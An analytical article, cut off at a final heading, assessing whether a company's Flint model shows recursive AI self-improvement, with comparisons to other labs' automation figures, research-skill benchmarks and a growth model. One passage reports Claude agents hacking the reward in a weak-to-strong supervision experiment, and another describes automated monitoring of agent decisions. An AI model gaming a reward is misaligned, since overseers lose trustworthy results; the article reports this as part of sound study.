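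Another company's model contributed more to making Inkling than Inkling itself did. Thinking Machines Lab trained the network from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, but began post-training with synthetic data from open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Thinking Machines says this first step used a small fraction of the computing power and that most of the post-training was large-scale reinforcement learning. Recursive does not say whether it also trained Flint on synthetic data from other models.

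DeepReinforce's Ornith-1.0, from June, was involved in its own training in a different way. ornith-ai's *Ornith-1.0-397B-FP8*, the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, calls Ornith a "self-improving family" of coding models. The four models range from 9 billion to 397 billion parameters. DeepReinforce made them by post-training existing models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with reinforcement learning, rather than pretraining its own.

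In ordinary reinforcement learning for coding, the model attempts a task inside a harness that people wrote. According to Open Source For You's *DeepReinforce Open Sources Ornith-1.0 Coding Models*, Ornith generates both the solution and the scaffold, roughly the plan and procedure that guide the attempt. Suppose the task is to repair a function that miscalculates dates. Under one scaffold, the model might run the tests, read the errors and edit a few lines at a time. Under another, it might rewrite the whole file. If the first leads to a correct solution three times out of four and the second only one time out of four, training makes the model more likely to produce scaffolds like the first and solutions like those that worked.

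This automates something engineers usually do by hand, but within a training process that DeepReinforce designed. Every model trained by reinforcement learning is self-improving in the sense that it learns from its own attempts. *Ornith-1*, the project's description of both generations, explains that the later version, Ornith-1.5, also proposes new tasks to train on. That gives the model some influence over what it learns, although somebody still has to make sure that the tasks are worth solving and the scoring is right.

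Outsiders have examined Ornith, but not how much the model contributed to its own training. In *Ornith-1.0*, Willison (2026) found that the licences of the two base models appeared to allow Ornith to be built on them, and ran the new model locally. In *Ornith-1.0-9B Brain Atlas*, the Hugging Face user juiceb0xc0de recorded the activity inside the smallest version on 8,965 prompts, and thought the model was more than another modified Qwen. An ablation that trained the same base model with a fixed scaffold would show what the scaffolds Ornith wrote for itself added.

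Cursor, which makes coding software, uses a related method for its model Composer 2.5. An agent's session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a single score at the end doesn't show which step went wrong. Robinson (2026) explains in *Recursive Model Improvement* that Cursor picks out a particular mistake, such as failing to use an available tool, and shows the same model that moment again with a hint. The hint changes the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, and Cursor then trains the model to give probabilities closer to those without the hint.

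This resembles the distillation that the Eureka Machine used to repair Flint after compression. Flint's teacher was the same model at higher precision, while Composer's is the same model with more information. In both cases the model "teaches itself" by supplying training signals, but it doesn't decide what to try, as a researcher would. Robinson, who works on Cursor's models, said people at the company design the tests and choose the behaviours they want. Robinson also saw the people who run the training as the next bottleneck, and hoped to automate the more monotonous parts of their work.

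### A better-documented case of one model training another

The closest parallel to Flint's arrangement came two weeks later, on 5 November, when Thinking Machines Lab announced Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The company had it fine-tune a much smaller model from another developer, Qwen3.5-4B. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), Inkling 2 Small wrote the evaluations, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected its own errors. The job took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426. The smaller model's prediction error on unseen data fell by about 15%.

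Recursive has published nothing this specific about what any of the Eureka Machine's work on Flint cost. Still, the figures come from the company that made Inkling 2 Small, and they describe one successful example. Fine-tuning a general model for a particular kind of data normally brings some improvement. It would be more useful to compare the result with what an engineer could achieve with the same $426, or with what an ordinary script could achieve by trying a few standard settings.

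Broader tests of these skills also exist. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the model scored 31.9% on PostTrainBench, which measures how well AI agents can post-train small models. Kimi K3 scored 31.5%, and another Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 36.8%. On 69 difficult kernel tasks, with ten hours to work on them, Inkling 2 Small solved 54 on average, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 60 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63. Even the weakest of the nine models tested solved 42.

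By November, general-purpose models from several companies could do difficult kernel work, so Flint's ability to write good kernels is no longer a sign that it is an unusual research system.

### The claims side by side

The table describes the work each company credits to AI, which in most cases is only part of the work that went into the model. The last column covers evidence from outside the company.

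| Model | Stages in which AI took part | From scratch or existing base | Who set the goals | Quantity reported | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flint | Nearly every part, with details for architecture, compression and kernels | From scratch | Recursive chose the product and target benchmarks; the rest is undisclosed | No share of the work; under four months in total | Speed and coding ability only |
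| GPT-5.3-Codex | Debugging of training, test analysis, harness, deployment | Not stated | OpenAI's staff | None | None of the AI's contribution |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Reinforcement learning experiments, harness | Not stated | Researchers, who also made critical decisions | 30–50% of one workflow; 30% gain on internal tests | None of the AI's contribution |
| Inkling | Fine-tuning after the main training | Finished Inkling, which the company had trained from scratch | People chose the behaviour; Inkling wrote the plan and test | No success rate | None of the demonstration |
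| Ornith-1.0 | Scaffolds and solutions in reinforcement learning | Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 | DeepReinforce | No share of the work | Local trials of the model only |
| Composer 2.5 | Training signals in reinforcement learning | Open base model | Cursor's staff | None | None of the AI's contribution |
| Qwen3.5-4B, as tuned by Inkling 2 Small | Evaluation, data and fine-tuning | Existing base | Thinking Machines Lab | 4 hours 17 minutes, $426, 15% lower error | None of the example |

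The lack of outside checks is a problem for all of these claims, and independent benchmark scores can't replace them. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives the model 31 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, 18 more than its predecessor, but the score doesn't show who improved the model.

### Where Flint goes further

Recursive says its AI contributed to more stages of model development than any of the other companies say theirs did. It says its system worked on data, architecture, optimizers, training recipes and the kernels that run the model. OpenAI's examples begin once training is under way, MiniMax's centre on reinforcement learning, and Ornith and Composer learn within a process that people designed. None of these other companies says that its AI chose the model's architecture or wrote its kernels.

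Flint's lead partly reflects how the companies describe their work. Recursive gives examples from three areas and only names the others, while MiniMax describes one workflow in detail. MiniMax also says that its research harness supports data pipelines and infrastructure, so its AI may have worked on more stages than the table shows. If the comparison counted only work that the companies describe step by step, Flint would still be ahead, mainly because of the architecture search, but by much less.

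Flint also began with random parameters, and the AI took part before that training started. Building a model this way is harder than improving an existing one. DeepReinforce could rely on the knowledge that Gemma and Qwen had acquired in pretraining, and if its reinforcement learning had failed, it would still have had two good models. The comparison is especially direct for Ornith's version with 35 billion parameters, the same total as the baseline for Flint's architecture search. DeepReinforce inherited trained parameters along with the design, whereas Recursive inherited at most a design and had to pretrain the network itself, so a poor choice of architecture or data could have spoiled the whole run.

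Recursive started from scratch with Flint, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Inkling. But Recursive credits an AI system with helping to make the early choices, while Thinking Machines Lab credits Inkling only with the fine-tuning session at the end.

### Where Flint does not go further

Flint is the smallest of the main models compared here, and it is not the strongest coder. Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified, while the original Flint scored 54.9% and 74.2%. Inkling uses 16 times as many active parameters, so Flint's scores are good for its size. Flint 1.1 has since matched Inkling on Terminal-Bench.

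Flint scored 89.7% on a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, while GPT-5.3-Codex and M2.7 scored 56.8% and 56.2% on the original. Inkling scored 54.3% on the original and 89.9% on the repaired version. GPT-5.3-Codex and M2.7 did slightly better than Inkling on the original, so they would probably also score about 90% on the repaired version.

GPT-5.3-Codex also set industry records when it came out, while Flint led a class of small models. OpenAI was therefore using AI on one of the most advanced training projects of its time, where a mistake could waste a lot of computing power. Recursive gave its system a wider range of jobs, but on a much smaller and cheaper project. It is hard to say which achievement is greater, and neither company has shown that its approach would work in the other's situation.

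Flint soon had stronger competition, even among laptop models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), published on 20 November, reports that the company's new model solved 48.2% of the tasks on DeepSWE v1.1, a software engineering benchmark. The company says this beats every open model under 100 billion parameters, and its chart includes Flint. The result comes from a competitor, but it suggests that the Eureka Machine has not given Recursive a lasting lead in model quality.

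Recursive also doesn't put a number on the AI's contribution, as MiniMax does. MiniMax's figure of 30–50% is vague and covers a single workflow, but it means that people or other tools still did at least half of the work there. Readers can ask what the percentage counts and whether it has changed since. They can't track "nearly every part" in this way, because Recursive could use the same phrase for a later model built with much more automation.

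Finally, Flint has not been reported to act on itself. As a coding agent, it could presumably edit a training script or look for bugs in its own inference software, as early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex did for OpenAI. Inkling even replaced its own parameters in the middle of a session. Recursive describes no comparable use of Flint, which it presents as the product.

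## What do measurements at the large AI laboratories show?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind, unlike Recursive, have quantified how much AI contributes to their own research. AI now writes most of the code at both companies, but neither company found in its own assessment that AI had made research even twice as fast.

*When AI Builds AI*, a summary by Toner, Beers and colleagues of a workshop on automating AI research, reports that observers disagree about what the growing use of AI in leading laboratories means. Some see it as a sign that fully automated research is on the way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

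### How much of Anthropic's code Claude writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, which matches Der Spiegel's figure. Merging code means adding it to the shared version that the company uses. Before Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. By September 2026 it was over 90%, according to a securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

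The May figure counts lines of code. Anthropic considers it conservative because its software fails to recognise some of Claude's lines, and the lines not attributed to Claude include code generated by other programs. The company's leaders had earlier given estimates of 90% or more, but those included scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* had asked for more detail about what an earlier claim of this kind covered and how Anthropic measured it. The September figure shows a real increase over May only if the filing counted code in the same way. Neither figure measures how much of the work behind the code Claude did.

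Anthropic has also published several figures for how much more its staff get done.

| What the figure measures | Period | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | Second quarter of 2026 | 2024 | 8 times |
| Code contributed per engineer per day | Third quarter of 2026 | 2024 | Over 45 times |
| Researchers' estimates of their own output | March 2026 | Working without AI | About 4 times |
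| Company's estimate of the speed of its research | August 2026 | Working without AI | Faster, but less than 2 times |

The first two rows come from counting code. Anthropic warned that the eightfold increase was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The third row is the median answer from 130 employees on research teams, who were asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

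The last row is from the company's August risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. August falls in the same quarter as the 45-fold increase in code, so very little of the extra code turned into faster research.

Some of Claude's work was on jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, it made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API, the interface that customers' programs use, by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes benefit customers but do not speed up the development of the next model.

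### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

In September, Anthropic tried to measure AI's part in research and development more directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the result as one of three measures that would let the public follow what happens inside AI companies. The other two cover how AI agents are overseen and how computing power is divided.

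IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its model development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation.

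The ratings use a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely without people. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. This appears to be the level at which Anthropic says Claude "leads" the work. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. None of the work reached AL5.

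The jump from 1% to 26% probably exaggerates how much changed in those six months, because the scale has thresholds. Suppose a task counts as led by Claude once Claude handles 85% of the steps. If Claude handled 70% of the steps in a typical task in February and 90% in August, the share of tasks it led could rise from almost nothing to a large fraction, even though its share of the steps grew by less than a third.

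Claude's share also depends on whether tasks are weighted by length. If Claude led 26 tasks of one hour each and people led 74 tasks of eight hours each, Claude would lead 26% of the tasks but only about 4% of the hours.

Using Claude as the judge is practical, since few people would want to rate thousands of tasks, but it may overstate the AI's role. An agent's work leaves a complete written record, whereas a researcher may make an important decision while walking to lunch and write only one sentence about it. A judgment based only on documents would therefore take in much more of the agent's contribution than of the researcher's.

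Anthropic also used Claude to judge how often Claude Code completes a job without needing correction. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that between September 2025 and May 2026, the success rate rose from less than 20% to 76% on open-ended problems and from 65% to 90% on routine tasks. Anthropic notes that changes in what engineers ask for can also affect these rates. Still, a rise this large on every type of task is hard to explain unless the models themselves improved.

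### Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that some parts of AI research and development are becoming automated, though people remain involved, and that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration". "End-to-end" means the whole process that leads to a better model, rather than a single step such as writing code.

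The main evidence comes from Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), which reports that AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capability had kept rising steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

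The 88% is a share of changes, whereas most claims about AI-written code measure a share of lines, so both figures can easily be high. If AI wrote 95 lines of a change and an engineer corrected five, the change would raise AI's share of the code and also count among the 88%. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generated 75% of new code across Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers reviewed it.

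The difference between Google DeepMind's remaining 12% and Anthropic's 26% also doesn't mean that Anthropic has automated twice as much. If a researcher gives Claude a high-level instruction and supervises the result, Anthropic can count the task as led by Claude, while Google DeepMind might count it as steered by a person.

AI may have contributed to progress even if the index is steady. Improvements tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so progress might have slowed without AI's help. As with Flint, there is no counterfactual to test this against.

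Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more enthusiastic account in a late November interview with the Financial Times. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) reported that he also credited it with the faster launch schedule, but did not claim that the loop runs on its own.

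The apparent reversal of the October finding may come mostly from how the term is used. The News International explains it as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. AI can be a major factor in that sense even if progress is no faster than it used to be. Researchers who rely on AI for debugging would lose a lot of time if they had to stop using it, even if their models improved just as quickly before AI could debug anything.

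The situation may also have changed between the two statements. Google released Argon on 13 October and three more versions of Gemini 4 by 18 November. The schedule is fast, but the versions make different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they do not represent four successive advances in capability.

The October report is stronger evidence than Kavukcuoglu's statement, because it rests on an index that could have shown an acceleration and did not, while Kavukcuoglu put no number on the effect. But both come from a company with something to gain. The head of a laboratory has reason to make its methods sound powerful in an interview. The company also has reason to avoid saying in a safety report that AI has greatly accelerated research, since that would be a warning sign and might require stricter precautions.

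### Why more code need not mean faster research

Writing code takes up only part of the time a laboratory spends developing a model. The hypothetical project below takes 20 weeks without AI. With AI, 90% of the coding takes almost no time, and people do the rest of the work at the same speed as before.

| Stage | Weeks without AI | Weeks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to try | 4 | 4 |
| Writing code | 5 | 0.5 |
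| Reviewing code | 2 | 3 |
| Waiting for experiments and training runs | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 16.5 |

The project is about 1.2 times as fast, as Amdahl's law would predict if coding was only a quarter of the work. Reviewing now takes longer because there is more code to read.

Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as the amount of code grew. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google, described the same shift from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. AI can do some of the reviewing too. When Anthropic reviewed past failures of its claude.ai service, it found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them.

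Evidence from ordinary software companies is similar. The technology publisher O'Reilly discussed data on 28 million automated workflows run by the company CircleCI. Programmers were far more active on feature branches, the separate copies of a program where they try out changes, while the flow of changes into the main version was flat or falling. Scientific American reported on a survey by DORA, a research programme on software delivery. The survey found that individual programmers seemed to become more effective with AI, but that companies had to withdraw or patch released code more often. These companies do not train frontier models, so the size of the effect may differ at a laboratory.

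AI laboratories often wait longer for chips than for anything else. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that recent growth in what models can do has come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same computation. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high.

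This makes automated research look more promising, because research produces better methods. It also helps explain why investors would back a company as small as Recursive. But Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find out whether a method works by trying it. If agents write ten training programs in an hour and the laboratory has enough free chips to run two, the other eight have to wait. Anthropic says its staff, working with highly capable models, now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

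A modest speed-up would also be hard to see. Suppose better methods normally cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. If research ran twice as fast, the computation needed would fall to a ninth, and people outside the company would probably notice. If research ran 1.2 times as fast, as in the table, it would fall to about 27% rather than 33%, which is easy to confuse with an ordinary good year. "No significant acceleration" is therefore compatible with AI having saved a fair amount of work.

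### Tests of research skill

Company-wide figures reflect both the AI's ability and everything else that limits a laboratory's work. Tests on fixed research problems isolate the AI's ability, and the results vary widely with the kind of problem.

Models do best when someone else has chosen the goal and how to measure success. With every release, Anthropic gives its new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the speedups depend on how slow the original program was and do not translate into faster training of real models.

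A project on weak-to-strong supervision gave the agents more freedom. The problem is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, just as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic measured progress as a share of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the weak supervisor scored 60% and the strong model trained on correct answers scored 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half of the gap.

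Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed the hypotheses and designed all the experiments themselves, while people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result is impressive, but the agents worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the two researchers, and the same agents also found ways to hack the reward. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

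Anthropic then tested Claude on the smaller, day-to-day decisions in research. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

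The researcher had chosen badly in all of these cases. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If one in ten of a researcher's decisions were bad and the rest were as good as those 127, a model with these two rates would improve on the researcher about a quarter of the time. The models' progress since November is more informative than their win over people.

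*TasteVal* (2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, is a better comparison with human experts, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or person being tested designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, but the same coding agent runs the experiments for everyone, so that programming speed is not mistaken for scientific skill.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, so it would need about 43 hours of chip time where the best expert used 100. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and on that trend they would have overtaken the best human attempts around the middle of 2026. A laboratory short of chips may gain more from choosing better experiments than from writing code faster.

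Models did much worse at judging untested ideas. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

With only 92 pairs, 60% means about 55 agreements, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Luck is even more likely to have raised the score when it is the best of several models' scores. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored near chance and one below it. The newer models are far stronger at most other things, so whatever the test measures has not improved with their other abilities.

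### Why good experimenters can be poor judges

People and AI systems can learn from the results of experiments they run. If Opus 5.5 tries a bad idea in TasteVal, it can see from the result that the idea was bad and design a better experiment next. But a model comparing two proposals has to predict how each would turn out, and it gets no result afterwards that would reveal a mistake.

The same difference affects how developers train models. Software can check within minutes whether a program runs or an experiment reaches its target, so developers can give a model a huge number of such tasks in reinforcement learning. It may take years to learn whether a research proposal was worth pursuing, and nobody learns what the rejected proposals would have produced.

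TasteVal compares results, while TASTE compares a model's opinions with those of experts, who could be wrong. People's estimated score of 77% suggests that many of the pairs are debatable, so some of the models' low scores may reflect reasonable disagreement. In addition, the proposals were about safety, and a model might be better at judging other kinds, such as proposals for a faster optimizer.

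How much this weakness matters depends on what drives progress. One view is that choosing the right problem is the most important part of research, so AI that can't do it will remain an assistant. Anthropic answers that breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Prime Intellect's speedrun agents lend this some support, because they made steady gains without inventing any fundamentally new method. But people had already chosen the problem the agents worked on, and better experimenters are of little use to a laboratory that lets poor judges choose its problems.

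### What Recursive's account lacks by comparison

Anthropic's 26% figure may be debatable, but it comes with a list of tasks, a scale and a method, none of which Recursive gives for Flint. The large laboratories have also published findings that make their automation look less dramatic, such as Google DeepMind's steady index and Anthropic's estimate that its research was less than twice as fast. Recursive's launch post reports no comparable limits on the Eureka Machine's contribution.

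Anthropic also gives some idea of how closely people watch its agents. In August, an automatic system checked more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection. Only about 50 of those go to a human reviewer, so most of the oversight is automated too. Recursive has given no such figures for the Eureka Machine.

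Recursive released Flint's weights and some of the Eureka Machine's programs from June, so outsiders can test what the process produced. But nobody outside Anthropic can re-rate its 15,000 tasks. Anthropic chose the records, built the categories and supplied the model that rated the tasks. It plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data, and they would check measures such as these ratings.

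Outsiders can already make limited measurements using public code. Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes that about 500 contributors made to OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. For each change, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce it alone and without AI tools. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's changes would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours.

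This comes closer to a counterfactual than a share of the code does, but it relies on AI models to estimate human working time, and it covers one software product, not the research behind a model. Direct measurement is also getting harder. METR (2026) found that its records of time per task were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once, and much of the work at these laboratories is now done that way.

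## Is Flint a case of recursive self-improvement?

The figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe how much of a laboratory's work AI does. Recursive self-improvement requires something more, because an AI system could do all the work on a new model and be no better at research afterwards. The case for seeing in Flint the start of an intelligence explosion, as Good described it, has four premises:

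1. AI did most of the research and development behind Flint.
2. Flint, or something learned in making it, improves the system that made it.
3. This improvement carries over into several further rounds.
4. AI's growing ability to do research outpaces the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

A loop can be recursive even if its gains fade or people do most of the work. But if making Flint did not improve the Eureka Machine, there is no loop, no matter how much of Flint the machine built.

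### How much of the work AI did

Flint supports the first premise only in part. The June tests make it believable that the Eureka Machine wrote the kernels itself, but Recursive doesn't say how much of the whole project the machine did, and the company chose the product and its target benchmarks. "Most" would also be a high share for 2026. Anthropic, which has some of the strongest models, rated Claude as leading 26% of its research and development work in August. Developing a small model is easier to automate than developing a frontier one, so Recursive may have automated a larger share, but its launch post doesn't establish that.

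### What Flint could give back to the Eureka Machine

Recursive's account of Flint's development describes the Eureka Machine helping to develop the model, but not the model helping to improve the Eureka Machine. The company presents such feedback only as a goal, in its plan for "a research process that improves with each model it produces". In July, Socher likewise told Amazon what would be possible "if we can close that loop properly". In December, Recursive reported changes to the training and tool use of Flint 1.1, which are not evidence that the Eureka Machine improved.

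The plan is also broader than it sounds, because a research process includes the people who run it. If Recursive's engineers learned from Flint which experiments to stop early, the process would have improved with the model even though no AI system had changed.

The most direct feedback would be to run the Eureka Machine's agents on Flint. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes gains in capability, which let AI do research tasks it could not do before, from gains in efficiency, which get more research out of the same computing power. Flint is far behind the leading coding models. If the Eureka Machine already uses one of those, switching to Flint would hardly extend what the machine can do, but might make it cheaper to run.

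Whether cheaper agents would help depends on what each experiment costs. Suppose a leading model finds a useful change in one attempt out of 20 and costs $2 per attempt, while Flint finds one in 60 attempts and costs 10 cents per attempt. Timing a kernel costs almost nothing, so a useful kernel change would cost $40 with the leading model and $6 with Flint. If each attempt also needed $5 of chip time to train a small network, the costs would rise to $140 and $306. Flint might therefore be worth using on kernels, but it would be a poor choice for the training experiments that a more capable successor depends on.

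Feedback does not have to pass through Flint's weights, though, because Recursive can reuse the infrastructure work, kernels and discoveries that the Eureka Machine produced along the way.

Infrastructure is the best candidate for recursive self-improvement. If the machine improved Recursive's training software so that each experiment took 20% less chip time, the same chips could run 25% more experiments for the next model. That would be real feedback, since the training software is part of the system that does the research, but Recursive reports no such gain.

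The kernels are less promising because they are for laptop chips, and Recursive's research system runs in Amazon's cloud. What the system learned about writing kernels could still speed up its own agents if they use open models on hardware that Recursive controls. If they use a commercial model over the internet, the model's provider runs the kernels, and Recursive can't change them.

The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* defines the term as a loop in which a system makes a lasting change that improves both its future performance and its ability to make further improvements. If the machine recorded that the output layer of a model like Flint tolerates 4-bit storage, that would help with the next such model, but it wouldn't make the machine better at research. A lesson about research itself, such as how long to train a candidate architecture before trusting its score, would help it find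 other improvements. Recursive says the machine builds on earlier experiments, but its description of Flint's development includes no lesson of this kind.

Counting every kind of reuse as recursion would also make the term very broad. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that almost any technology has contributed to its own improvement. Computer chips, for instance, run the software that engineers use to design better chips. AI may be different, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), because it replaces people in a growing share of the work, so each advance speeds up more of the research behind the next one. Some feedback from Flint to the Eureka Machine is therefore likely, but a small, one-off gain would not distinguish Recursive from any other company that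 reuses its own tools.

### A loop that runs on other companies' models

In June, the Eureka Machine probably ran on other developers' language models. If Recursive switched to a newer model and the machine became twice as productive, Flint would not have contributed to the gain. Any self-improvement would be happening at the company that made the language model rather than at Recursive.

The same objection applies to systems that rewrite their own research agents. AIDE², from the company Weco, wraps a second loop around a research agent, as Bilevel Autoresearch does. According to the website Noqta, the outer loop tests each modified agent on a varied set of tasks and keeps the change only if the agent beats the previous best. AIDE² comes closer than Flint to satisfying the second premise because it produces a better research agent. But the outer loop runs on Claude, which doesn't change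 as the inner agent improves.

How much this matters depends on what counts as part of the system. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) asks what the "self" is. No AI project is self-contained, since they all need chips and electricity from elsewhere. If the "self" is the whole AI industry, Flint may contribute a little, because anyone can build on its open weights. But Recursive's plan is about its own research process, and judging that means leaving out improvements the company merely buys.

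Chen and colleagues sorted self-improving systems by whether they improve their behaviour in use, their parameters, the evaluator that judges them, or the research process itself. The three parts of Flint's development that Recursive describes in detail (architecture, compression and kernels) improved a separate model, so they fit none of these groups. Flint is consistent with the second premise but provides no direct evidence for it. Recursive has a plan and several plausible ways to carry it out, but describes no case in which making Flint improved the Eureka Machine.

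### Whether the improvement lasts

Flint can't show that improvements carry over from round to round, because it is the product of a single round. Flint 1.1 hardly counts as a second round, since Recursive kept the same pretrained base. The June tests came before Flint, but Recursive hasn't said how the Eureka Machine changed between those tests and the end of the project.

Later rounds are harder partly because they need harder tests. Flint 1.1 solves 91.5% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro v2, so a successor could gain at most 8.5 points, and the score would soon be too close to its maximum to guide a research loop. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes an experimental system that improves its evaluator along with its agents. The evaluator stays fixed during each phase so that scores remain comparable. At a checkpoint, the system can replace the evaluator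 with one that does better on examples with trusted answers, and it then discards the old scores. Recursive, by contrast, measured Flint on benchmarks that other people had written.

### Whether the gains would fade

Progress may slow down even if there is feedback and it lasts. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but researchers use up the easy improvements first. Chan and colleagues compare these two effects using a standard model from the economics of innovation.

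Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research effort. Then:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *E*^λ / *A*^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to effort. Doubling the effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort improves the software half as fast once the software is twice as good.

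Now suppose that AI does all the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *E* gives:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ − β)

Each time *A* doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how long better methods take to halve the computation needed to train a model to a given ability.

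| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 76% | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5 | About 14 months |
| 0 | 100% | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 22.5 months |
| −0.3 | 123% | 4.5, 5.5, 6.8, 8.4, 10.3 | About 36 months |

The values in the top row, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, are averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. With these values, progress would be more than ten times as fast after about 17 months, so progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks. If the formula held forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Chan and colleagues point out that this can't happen, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

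The estimates are also very uncertain. Progress accelerates if the ratio λ/β is above 1, and the central estimates for the three areas range from 1.2 to 1.9. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third is entirely above 1, so gains could still fade in the other two areas.

An average λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, when one would expect them to get in each other's way. One possible explanation is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, and the estimates credited researchers with gains that came from computing power. Chan and colleagues warn of this bias, and also note that most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools around a model, which could make the true ratio higher.

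Flint gives no basis for choosing between the rows of the table, because it is a single model, people did some of the work, and Recursive hasn't reported how hard each improvement was to find.

### How strong the loop is today

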